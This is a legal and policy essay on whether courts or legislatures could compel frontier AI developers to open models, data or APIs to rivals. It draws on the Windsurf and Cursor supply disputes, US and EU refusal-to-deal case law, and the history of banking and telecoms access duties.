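# Compelled Access to Frontier AI Models, Data and APIs: Lessons from Banking and Telecoms

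## What compelled access means for a frontier AI developer

Compelled access is a legal duty on a firm (the provider) to let rivals or other third parties (the recipients) use something it controls. Courts, regulators and legislatures have placed such duties on telephone companies and banks, and some scholars now want to extend them to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

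A dispute over Cursor, a code editor built around AI models that it buys from several developers, illustrates the issue. In August 2026, SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the maker of the Grok models, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, according to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026). It proposed a shutoff date of November 12, the longest notice the contract provided for, and said it would not supply its next model, Astra, at all. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. A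 Cursor co-founder said the two sides were talking, Euronext reported, and within hours Anthropic announced plans for more computing capacity to run its Claude models in Cursor.

Suppose the talks had failed and SpaceX had asked a federal court to make OpenAI keep selling. The notice is real, but this lawsuit is hypothetical. An order covering only the old models would lose most of its value within months, so SpaceX would want Astra too. OpenAI would reply that it relies on custom contracts with large partners to enforce its terms and keep the integration safe, and that a judge can't make it trust SpaceX. It might add that a rival could use the access for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. The judge would then have to set a price and a volume, decide what OpenAI may monitor and when it may cut the connection,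 and determine who pays if somebody misuses the model through Cursor. Given Anthropic's announcement, SpaceX would also face the question of whether Cursor needs OpenAI at all.

### A remedy or a standing duty

Such an order can arise in two ways. One is as a remedy, which a court or competition authority imposes after finding that a particular firm broke competition law. In the United States, the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys-general and private plaintiffs such as rivals can all bring civil antitrust cases (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The remedy binds only the defendant, and the judge fits it to the violation.

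The violation that matters most here is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market by denying or degrading an input they need. A developer has a motive to do this when it sells models to companies and also competes with them. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes Anthropic moving into legal and financial software, where it competes with firms that build on general-purpose models, possibly its own. Foreclosure does not require an outright cutoff. *The Inference Bottleneck: A Formal Model of Vertical Foreclosure in AI Markets* (2026) analyses how a provider can shut out downstream rivals through discriminatory access terms, even without predatory pricing. Its firm-level figures compare risks under stated assumptions, so a plaintiff could use its account of the mechanism but could hardly rely on the figures.

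Winning such a case is difficult. A plaintiff may argue that the asset is an essential facility, roughly an input that rivals need and cannot reproduce. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says this is very hard to prove and cites a dispute over LinkedIn's attempts to stop a company from copying data from its site. The district court found the essential-facilities and refusal-to-deal claims implausible. It did stop LinkedIn from blocking access, but on other legal grounds.

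The second source is a standing duty in a statute or regulation. It binds a whole class of firms from the day it takes effect, without proof that any of them did wrong. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (Cennamo and Meyers, 2026) traces both kinds of obligation through telecoms, the 2004 Microsoft antitrust case and European payments law. (Apple and Google were among the companies supporting the project.) Existing duties may not cover a case like Cursor's at all. The EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, as Constantin points out, but do nothing for those a provider drops.

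Compelled access also differs from an ordinary contract claim, because the provider must supply a customer it never promised to supply, or one its contract allows it to drop. If OpenAI had promised to supply Cursor until 2028, a court that held it to that promise would be enforcing an agreement OpenAI had made.

Most proposals for AI would impose standing duties. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that anyone shut out of foundation models might suffer a great economic disadvantage, so governments had a case for requiring non-discriminatory access. They drew parallels with electricity supply and European telecoms law. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off the coding start-up Windsurf prompted Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), which proposes that a developer that sells model access to outsiders must not discriminate unreasonably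 among similarly situated customers in access, price, speed or quality. The developer's own products would count as customers in this comparison. Ramzanali and Rajan would allow exceptions for unlawful activity, the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. They consider a federal statute, an FTC rule, an antitrust remedy and voluntary principles, and prefer the statute because litigation would have to proceed developer by developer.

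*The Inference Bottleneck: Antitrust and Neutrality Duties in the Age of Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) proposes duties of equal service quality, transparent routing and non-discriminatory terms that would apply only where observable evidence indicates that a provider functions as a gatekeeper.

All of these duties require equal treatment, which is weaker than a duty to supply. A developer that sells its newest model to nobody does not discriminate under Ramzanali and Rajan's rule. Giving rivals access to a model that its developer keeps in-house would require a stronger legal duty, but the case for containing such a model will often be stronger too.

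### What a frontier developer holds

"Access to the model" can mean several different things. At the centre are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell API access instead: the customer sends requests to the developer's servers and gets back answers. The developer can log those requests, limit them and cut them off. It can also surround the model with safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and account checks that limit harmful use. (API stands for application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another.)

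Many developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Typically the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a version of the model on them and keeps it on its own servers. A law firm might use a model that drafts in its house style without holding the weights.

A developer also holds two kinds of data. The model learned from training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code, and examples that people wrote or graded for training. User-interaction data builds up afterwards, as people prompt the model and correct or rate its replies. Developers can use this data to find where their models fail, which makes it valuable to rivals. It also contains a lot of private information that users have shared.

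Model weights, data and API access differ most in whether the provider can take them back. A provider can close an API account immediately, but if it demands the return of weights or a database, it cannot be sure that no copy remains.

Because of that difference, the terms containment and proliferation recur in arguments about opening a frontier model. Containment means keeping a dangerous capability within a limited set of holders and uses. In AI safety, the word can also mean stopping an AI system from escaping its developer's control, which is a separate problem. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to holders whom no one has vetted or can restrain. For example, a developer might contain an ability to find flaws in widely used software by offering it only to a few security teams. If an extortion gang obtained the same ability, that would be proliferation. Weights can proliferate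 through a single theft. API access spreads capability more slowly, through misuse or distillation, and the provider has some chance of noticing.

Governments also restrict access to models. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a US export control aimed at keeping them from foreign nationals, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion, a litigation software company that employs Canadian developers, sued the US government because Anthropic had acted on the government's order. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court to restore its access while it challenged the directive. A rival seeking compelled access would instead sue the developer, or rely on a statute against it, but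 may face the same kind of restriction.

### What banks and telephone companies had to open

In banking, the duty covers customers' accounts. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) was adopted in 2015, and its main rules applied from January 2018. It requires banks that offer online payment accounts to let authorised third parties read account information and start payments if the customer consents. Banks may not require a contract with the third party first. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority's 2017 open banking order required the nine largest current-account providers to build common APIs for the same purposes. The order falls between a remedy and a standing duty because the authority had investigated the market and found that competition worked badly, but did not have to find that any bank broke the law. In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank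 Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their own financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued the detailed rule, which extends to third parties the consumer authorises, only in October 2024. Banks sued, the bureau decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it in the meantime.

In telecoms, the duty covers the network itself. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires every carrier to interconnect with others, directly or indirectly, so that a customer of one company can call a customer of another. Incumbents, the established local telephone companies, must also lease parts of their networks, such as the line into a customer's home, to competitors at regulated rates, and let competitors install equipment in their exchanges. In Europe, a regulation adopted in December 2000 imposed local-loop unbundling,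 which required incumbents with significant market power to lease out the pair of copper wires between the exchange and the subscriber. A 2002 directive gave national regulators broader powers to impose access on operators they found dominant. Vipra and Korinek cite this directive as a precedent for AI.

Neither the banking nor the telecoms regime fits frontier AI well. Open banking depends on customers' permission to share their data, and the closest equivalent a frontier developer holds is the record of a user's own conversations. No customer can consent to the release of model weights. API access is more like a leased copper line, because the owner keeps the line and can disconnect it, subject to the rules. Releasing weights to a rival would hand over a complete, working copy of the developer's most valuable asset, and neither regime requires anything similar.

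### Neighbouring kinds of access

Regulators and researchers sometimes get access to models too, to test them. For example, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Because such inspectors do not build competing products, they may be able to work under confidentiality and isolation conditions that would make access useless to a rival. A statute that gives inspectors access to a model therefore does not entitle competitors to access it.

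A developer that chooses to release an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Ramzanali and Rajan note, however, that some popular models come with licences that leave the developer some control over large users. Compelled access can be much narrower, because an order can name a single recipient. If that recipient received weights and failed to guard them, though, the effect could approach that of open release.

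AI companies also make access claims over other companies' platforms. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta, as an interim measure, to suspend terms that excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. A few months earlier xAI and its sister company X Corp. had sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its app store rankings. They sought damages and an order against the alleged tactics, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk accuses Apple and OpenAI of stifling AI competition* (2025). In November 2025 the judge refused, without explanation, to dismiss the case, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). In both disputes the AI companies want distribution through a messaging service or an app store, and neither dispute would require anyone to give others access to a model.

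As far as public reports show, no court or regulator had ordered a developer to open a frontier model to rivals by early December 2026, so the drafter of the first such order would have no earlier one to copy. The American judgment that requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors is close, but it concerns a search engine. The antitrust inquiries that Bologa (2026) describes in *AI Antitrust*, published on December 1, mostly concern other layers of the industry: the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open models.

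### The decisions an order has to make

Cennamo and Meyers break a mandate into interlocking choices: where in the value chain to grant access, to whom, on what technical and commercial conditions, and at what price. An order against a frontier developer has to settle these and several more, because the asset can be dangerous. In a workable sequence, the decisions are:

1. whether to compel access at all;
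2. which asset to open, from a metered API to the weights;
3. which rivals qualify as recipients;
4. how to secure the connection between provider and recipient, a problem that open banking has already faced;
5. how to protect the system that the provider, the recipient and everyone else's customers share, as telephone regulators had to;
6. who pays when access causes harm;
7. when the provider may make a security refusal, that is, refuse or restrict access because of a risk to security or safety;
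8. whether the order is compatible with export controls and AI safety law;
9. whether the order would defeat containment, by spreading a capability that the developer or the state is trying to hold back.

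## Deciding whether access should be compelled at all

Firms may normally choose their customers, so anyone who wants to compel access has to show that a refusal causes harm that competition will not repair. For frontier models, most of the evidence comes from one 2025 dispute between Anthropic and the code editor Windsurf.

### The Windsurf dispute

According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the AI coding company Windsurf, formerly Codeium, had annualised revenue of $100 million by April 2025, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. Windsurf let users choose among several developers' models and recommended Claude. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all the capacity it supplied for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking.

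Windsurf's protest, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), is now on the website of Cognition, which later bought the company. Windsurf wrote that it had always been willing to pay. It could get some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough at such short notice. It therefore removed free users' direct access to Claude and let them connect with their own Anthropic API keys. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and recommended it as a strong alternative.

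Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told a technology conference that the main one was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, because it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that computing capacity was short and that Anthropic wanted to use it for lasting partnerships. Ramzanali and Rajan point to a further incentive, as Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code.

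OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company. Cognition's purchase was reported on July 14, and two days later Windsurf's paying users had built-in access to Claude Sonnet 4, which they could previously use only with their own API keys.

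The dispute is good evidence that a developer can disable part of a customer's product within days, and will do so because of who is about to own the customer. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm. Some users left, but Windsurf found substitutes and had Claude back in about six weeks. Anthropic restored access even though Windsurf's new owner also competed with Claude Code, so it seems to have worried more about OpenAI than about rival coding tools, although it may also have had more computing capacity by then. Ramzanali and Rajan cite one similar later incident, in January 2026, when Anthropic restricted xAI's use of its models through Cursor.

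### How concentrated the market is

Competition law restrains a single firm's refusal to deal only if the firm has a great deal of market power. Ramzanali and Rajan take their market share figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In December 2025 Menlo put Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs at 40%, OpenAI's at 27%, Google's at 21% and Meta's at 8%. OpenAI held half at the end of 2023.

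On these numbers, most plaintiffs would lose before a court considered the refusal itself. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market. In the EU, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% share, though still possible, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies*. A year ago, Anthropic's share was about 40% and OpenAI's was well below that. A judge would need newer figures and should ask what they measure. API spending excludes companies' use of open-weight models on their own machines and developers' use of their models in their own products, such as ChatGPT.

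A plaintiff would argue for a narrower market, such as AI coding, where the three largest suppliers had a combined 86% share, again by Menlo's count. That is an oligopoly, and American law does not prohibit three firms from independently refusing to deal. EU law does recognise collective dominance, where firms have structural links or tacitly coordinate, but nobody has shown either among the leading developers.

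### The American tests

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly by exclusionary means. It seldom requires even a monopolist to help its rivals. Plaintiffs seeking to compel such help have relied on two lines of cases.

The essential facilities doctrine goes back to 1912, when the Supreme Court made a group of railways share the bridges and terminals at St Louis. A federal appeals court gave the doctrine its usual form in 1983, in MCI's suit against AT&T over access to local telephone networks. The plaintiff must prove that:

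1. a monopolist controls the facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denied the competitor its use;
4. the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

In SpaceX's hypothetical suit over Cursor, denial would be easy to prove because OpenAI announced the cutoff publicly. Feasibility would probably be easy to prove too, because thousands of application developers already rely on OpenAI (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). But the claim would fail on duplication, even if OpenAI were a monopolist. Ramzanali and Wheeler estimate that building a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Cursor does not have to build one, because it can buy from Anthropic or Google, and its new owner already makes Grok.

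*Aspen Skiing* (1985) offers a different route, based on how the monopolist behaved. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and a smaller firm, Highlands, owned the other. For years they sold a joint ticket. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had turned away profitable sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason. This suggested that it expected to gain later from a weakened rival.

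The Court narrowed that route in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon, the incumbent telephone company in New York, had filled rivals' orders for network access slowly and badly, in breach of its duties under the 1996 Telecommunications Act. A law firm that bought its service from one of those rivals sued under the Sherman Act and lost. Justice Scalia's opinion placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so the Court could infer nothing about its motives from its reluctance. Verizon also did not sell the services the rivals wanted to the public. The Court added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and that the doctrine had no role where a regulator could already order access. Its other reasons for caution apply well beyond telephones. Forced sharing may discourage investment by both sides, it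 brings competitors into negotiations where they might collude, and it requires judges to act as central planners, setting prices and terms.

Lower courts have since tightened the test. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), an appeals court looked for three things: the defendant had ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing, its only conceivable reason was to give up short-term profit to exclude competition, and it already sold the product to other similar customers. A 2021 decision in the FTC's case against Facebook is even closer to AI because it concerned access to APIs, which Facebook had refused to competing apps. The judge held that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful, even if Facebook had adopted it to limit competition. Revoking a particular app's existing access might be unlawful, but Facebook's revocations were too old to justify a court order.

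Windsurf's facts satisfy part of this test. Anthropic ended a course of dealing that it had entered freely, it sold the same models to others, and Windsurf offered to pay. But Anthropic let Windsurf's users connect with their own keys, whereas the ski company would not sell to Highlands at any price. The capacity shortage matters even more, because if Anthropic could sell the same computing time to somebody else, it gave up no profit by dropping Windsurf, and the inference in *Aspen Skiing* fails. A plaintiff would have to prove from internal records that the shortage was a pretext. It would be similarly hard to rebut OpenAI's stated reason for dropping Cursor, which was distrust of the new owner.

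American antitrust law gives a rival almost no way to compel access to a model that its developer has never sold to anyone. The rival has no earlier dealing to rely on, and under *Trinko* a court is unlikely to create a market for something the defendant keeps for itself.

### The European tests

In the EU, Article 102 of the treaty prohibits abuse of a dominant position. Whether a firm must give access under it depends heavily on whom the firm built the asset for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) reserve the strictest test for an input that a dominant firm developed solely for its own use.

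That test comes from *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network, the only nationwide one. The publisher lost because it could sell through shops, kiosks and the post, and had not shown that a second network would be unviable for a newspaper as large as its competitor's. Under *Bronner*, access can be compelled only if the refusal has no objective justification and two other conditions are met. First, the input must be indispensable, so the firm seeking access cannot realistically duplicate it, cannot get an equivalent elsewhere, and needs it to compete viably. A substitute normally defeats the claim even if it is less advantageous. Second, the refusal must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from that firm.

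In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's General Court softened these conditions when it upheld a Commission order requiring Microsoft to disclose the information that rival server software needed to work smoothly with Windows. The court did not require that the refusal drive rivals out of the market entirely, because survival in a few niches does not count as effective competition. For intellectual property, earlier cases had also required that the refusal block a new product. After *Microsoft*, a refusal that limited technical development was enough, although a company that merely wants to copy the owner's product still cannot compel access.

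Under *Bronner*, a rival could hardly win access to an in-house frontier model while other developers sell something comparable. The rival could succeed only if the model's developer had a lead that others could not close in a commercially useful time. The Commission treats the time needed to duplicate an input as relevant, so a lead of several years might qualify. A few months probably would not be enough, and even open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

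A different line of cases applies to a model that its developer already sells through an API. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app that finds and reserves charging points for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google provided templates for outside developers to adapt their apps, but only for media and messaging. It refused, at first because no suitable template existed and later citing security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

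According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), *Bronner*'s indispensability condition does not apply where a dominant firm developed a platform so that others could use it. Refusing access can then be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive to consumers. It can also be an abuse if the excluded company has kept growing, as long as the refusal could hinder competition. The Court reasoned that freedom of contract, property rights and the incentive to invest justify a strict test for private assets but carry less weight once the owner has opened the platform. In October 2025 Italy's Council of State substantially confirmed the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *Italy the administrative court of appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

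The Court also held that Google could justify its refusal if no template existed for that kind of app and building one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise, Google had to develop the template within a reasonable time. It could charge for the work, taking account of Enel's needs, the actual cost and an appropriate benefit for Google.

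An AI developer will often be unable to use the first part of this defence, because thousands of third parties already use its standard API. That part would matter more if the recipient wanted something new. If Cursor needed a custom integration, for instance, OpenAI could ask for time and money to build it safely, or prove that it could not be built safely.

If Anthropic had been dominant, Windsurf would have had a respectable claim under European competition law. The Commission's examples of restrictions that may be abusive include cutting off existing customers who compete downstream and whose orders are ordinary, and denying particular firms an input developed for third parties. Neither example requires the input to be indispensable. Anthropic would have argued that scarce capacity made the cut necessary, and it would have had to prove this.

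How far *Android Auto* extends is uncertain. The day after the judgment, Chillin'Competition's *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (I)* (2025) predicted that it could, with stress on "could", affect *Bronner* far more than the *Google Shopping* ruling had. The Commission's Guidelines take a broad view, but they do not bind the courts, and the law firm Freshfields objects that they favour the parts of the case law that make enforcement easier. It is also unclear whether a developer that gives a dangerous model to ten vetted security teams has developed it for third parties, which matters a great deal for safety. On a literal reading of the Commission's example it may have, and an eleventh firm could then sue for access without proving indispensability. Developers would then have a reason not to share such models with anyone. A court could avoid this result by treating a restricted release as a separate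 product with its own admission criteria, but no court has yet said so.

### A stricter test or a broader duty

Scholars disagree about whether the existing tests are too hard or too easy for a rival to meet. Zapata Sevilla argues for strict tests in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024), building on the competition law scholar Nicolas Petit's "moligopoly" thesis that large technology companies hold monopolies in their core markets while competing hard with one another for new ones. On this view, regulators should limit monopoly profits where a market has tipped to one firm and mostly leave contested markets alone. Zapata Sevilla places general-purpose AI among the contested markets. Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to attack Google's search business, and Google had to respond.

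If that is right, the chance to expand into legal software or coding tools helps pay for the underlying model, and forced access would reduce that chance. One reply is that these companies have already recouped their research spending from monopoly profits. Zapata Sevilla answers that this leaves out failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus.

The article concedes that European courts have been moving away from indispensability, and that the condition may be too strict for digital markets. It would focus instead on the provider's justification and, following *Aspen Skiing*, find an abuse only where the sole explanation for the refusal is a wish to exclude all competition. This would give providers strong, perhaps excessive, protection, because almost any developer can point to a capacity shortage or a security concern, and one plausible reason would be enough. *Android Auto* has also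 superseded part of the argument, since the Court held that investment incentives do not justify the indispensability condition for a platform built for others to use. The argument remains strong for models that a developer keeps to itself.

Ramzanali and Rajan want a broader duty, and their draft statute shows what it would involve. Modelled on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, it would extend their ban on unreasonable discrimination among similarly situated customers to rate limits, reliability and the availability of model versions. A provider could still sell different tiers of service at different prices. It could not:

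- bundle a model with products that supplying the model does not require;
- steer scarce computing power towards its affiliates;
- charge customers for switching to other models or using several at once;
- use a customer's confidential business information to compete with it.

It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on service quality and refusals.

Anthropic might have been able to cut off Windsurf under this rule, although Ramzanali and Rajan say it could not have. Anthropic would have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to an independent one, and the draft does not define that phrase. The ban on steering scarce computing power to affiliates would not have stopped Anthropic from favouring unrelated customers. To get the result they want, Ramzanali and Rajan should state in the draft that actual or expected ownership by a competitor is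 not a ground for different treatment.

The draft's exceptions raise a harder problem. A provider would not have to serve an entity controlled by a foreign adversary, named on a federal sanctions or export-control list, or identified by the government as a national security, intelligence or law enforcement risk. Nor would it have to obstruct compliance with the law. Another exception covers malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity and security incidents.

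Suppose the recipient is a lawful American start-up that competes with the provider, keeps its API keys in a shared document and has already lost them once. No foreign adversary controls it, it is not on any list, and serving it breaks no law. Only the exception for security incidents might help the provider, but it is badly drafted. Read literally, it means only that the statute does not require a provider to "protect against" illegal activity or to "prevent or respond to" incidents. The provider would be free to neglect security, which can hardly be the purpose, and would gain no right to refuse anyone.

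The statute could let a provider refuse or restrict access when a recipient fails published security requirements that the provider applies to its own products and all comparable customers. The same clause would require the provider to restore access once the recipient complies. This would be better than stating that nothing in the statute prevents a provider from taking such measures, because a provider could then refuse any competitor by predicting an incident. Without the narrower clause, the provider's best argument is that careless and careful customers are not similarly situated, which a court might accept, but only after litigation.

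European law leaves a similar gap. *Android Auto* protects the security of the provider's own platform, but stolen keys may harm people elsewhere without affecting that platform. To rely on that harm, the provider would have to plead a public interest, which the Commission expects to be genuine and objectively defined, for instance in legislation or an impartial technical standard. The provider would also have to show that a milder measure, such as a lower usage limit, would not have been enough.

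The EU could have created a standing duty to provide access by extending the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest online platforms, which already restricts self-preferencing and discriminatory access. Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that the Commission had recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services. Since the Act's list of regulated services does not include general-purpose models, Article 102 remains the main route to compelled access. Zapata Sevilla would welcome that outcome. European courts no longer require proof of indispensability where a statute already mandates access, so a new duty would also weaken that strict test. Zapata Sevilla argues that more than twenty years of supposedly temporary access regulation in telecoms have produced more regulation.

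### What unbundling cost in American telecoms

The 1996 Telecommunications Act is the largest American experiment with compelled access. Under the Act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided which parts of their networks incumbents had to lease to competitors. Its list of seven network elements included the line to the customer's home, local switching, transmission between exchanges, and the computer systems used for ordering and billing. A competitor could lease the whole set, known as the unbundled network element (UNE) platform, and sell telephone service without owning any equipment.

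State regulators set the rents by a formula called total element long-run incremental cost. They estimated what each element would cost in an efficient network that used the best available technology but kept the existing exchange locations. They ignored what the incumbent had actually spent. Incumbents objected that nobody runs such a network. The economist Jerry Hausman added that the formula gave competitors a free option, because they could wait to see whether an investment succeeded, lease it at cost if it did, and leave the incumbent with the loss if it failed.

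The courts repeatedly rejected the FCC's list, though the Supreme Court upheld the price formula in 2002. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the FCC had not seriously considered whether competitors needed each element, as the Act required, because it had treated almost any extra cost or loss of quality as proof of need. In 2002 an appeals court in Washington sent a revised list back to the FCC. It also struck down a rule that made incumbents share the high-frequency part of a line with broadband competitors, partly because the FCC had ignored competition from cable. In 2004 that court struck down the requirement to lease switching for households. The FCC then dropped the requirement, and new orders for the UNE platform ended in 2005. AT&T, then a long-distance company that used the platform heavily, had already stopped seeking new residential customers.

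Entry was substantial but temporary. At the end of 2004, competitors served nearly a fifth of American telephone lines, about half of them over the UNE platform. Researchers disagree about whether this led companies to build networks. Supporters expected leasing to be a stepping stone that let entrants gather customers before investing in networks of their own. But Crandall, Ingraham and Singer (2004) compared states and found that where leasing was cheap, competitors' own lines grew more slowly relative to leased ones. Hazlett and Caliskan (2008) found that telephone companies' broadband subscriptions grew faster relative to cable's after the FCC lifted sharing duties in 2003 and 2005. By contrast, Willig and colleagues (2002), in a study that AT&T submitted to the FCC, found that lower rents were associated with more investment by incumbents, as competition theory might predict.

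None of these studies is decisive. The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002 bankrupted many entrants regardless of the rules, while households were giving up fixed lines for mobile phones and cable. Much of the research also came from economists paid by one side or the other. Larger European studies tend to support the American critics, but their findings are more mixed. Grajek and Röller (2012) found that stricter access regulation was associated with lower investment by both incumbents and entrants across 20 countries. In the United Kingdom, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) found that unbundling had little effect on the number of broadband connections but raised their speed. The evidence suggests that compelled leasing at low prices brings in competitors quickly and discourages some network construction, while service may improve where entrants install their own equipment.

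### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Frontier AI has a similar cost structure. A developer spends heavily on training before it earns anything, then comparatively little on each request. An order that priced API access at the cost of answering requests would repeat Hausman's problem, since the developer would bear the cost of every failed training run but share the gains from successful ones. This is a strong objection to regulated cost-based prices, but a much weaker one to a neutrality rule, which lets the developer set its own price as long as it offers that price evenly.

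Telecoms networks hold their value much longer than frontier AI models. Copper lines last for decades, and the incumbents had built theirs as protected monopolies. AI developers lose their lead within months, and Menlo's figures show OpenAI's share falling from half to about a quarter in two years. The FCC and the courts took eight years to settle which network elements competitors could lease. If a court took even ten months to rule on access to a frontier model, competitors might no longer want it. Capacity is also a greater constraint in AI, because a rival's requests compete with everyone else's for scarce processors, whereas a leased line serves a customer who would otherwise be on the incumbent's own service.

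Fast turnover among leading developers usually weighs against compelling access, because a customer whom one developer refuses can go to the next leader. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its position for a few months after a major release. A start-up that loses the best model for those months may not survive to see the next leader. They add that the leader might stop changing if models became better at improving themselves than people are at improving them. The Windsurf dispute supports the point about speed, since it ended before a court could have heard it. But Windsurf survived, and one case can't show how many other start-ups would not.

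If a legislature accepts the serial-monopoly argument, it should create a duty to supply before any refusal occurs, rather than rely on antitrust suits. A regulator would need the power to order supply within days, and the duty would need an expiry date that forces a new review of the market. The duty should require only equal treatment, and only for models that developers already sell. Compelling a developer to supply a model it has not released to anyone needs much stronger proof, namely that no other developer's model will do and that the developer's lead will outlast the proceedings.

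## Choosing which asset to open

Once a court or legislature decides to compel access, the drafter has to name the asset. The choice depends on how much the recipient can do with the asset and whether the provider can get it back if something goes wrong. The table ranks six candidates by how much a recipient can do with them, from least to most.

| Asset | Competitive problem it addresses | What leaks | What the provider can still see | What happens on revocation |
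|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-interaction data | Rivals with few users cannot learn where models fail | Private information, and the model's replies if the order includes them | Nothing after delivery | Deliveries stop, but copies remain |
| Training data | Collecting and licensing data is expensive | Trade secrets, copyrighted and personal material | Nothing after delivery | Deliveries stop, but copies remain |
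| API access with safeguards | A competing product loses a model its users want | The model's answers, which can train another model | Requests, volumes and accounts | Service stops at once, but saved answers remain |
| API access with fewer safeguards | The provider's own specialist product can do work that competing products cannot | The same, plus answers on dangerous subjects | Requests, volumes and accounts | Service stops at once, but saved answers remain |
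| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | Rivals cannot adapt the model to a specialist job | Answers from an altered model that may refuse less | The training examples, the altered model and its use | The provider deletes the altered model, but saved answers remain |
| A copy of the weights | Rivals depend on the provider for price, capacity and continued supply | The whole model | Nothing, unless the recipient reports it | The recipient deletes its copy, but nobody can verify that no other exists |

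Some assets that a recipient can do little with are still hard to take back. Data is as hard to recall as weights, and it ranks low in usefulness only because the recipient still has to train something with it, whereas API access provides a working model on the first day. In disputes like Windsurf's and Cursor's, the customer loses a model that it was offering to its own users. API access with ordinary safeguards would restore it, so a court would have no reason to order anything stronger.

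### The two kinds of data

The case for opening data is that the largest developers learn from users their rivals do not have. The Federal Trade Commission has warned that a few firms with large stores of data could gain an advantage nobody can overcome. Abbott and Marar of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, disagree in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*. They argue that developers can buy, license or collect training data in a competitive market, and that a duty to share it would discourage companies from building the services that generate it. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 held a commanding lead in September 2023, but seventeen laboratories had surpassed it by November 2024.

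This is good evidence that training data did not keep rivals out, but weaker evidence about user-interaction data. Abbott and Marar also put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 61% in December 2025, four times Gemini's, so OpenAI could see far more of what people ask and where the answers disappoint them.

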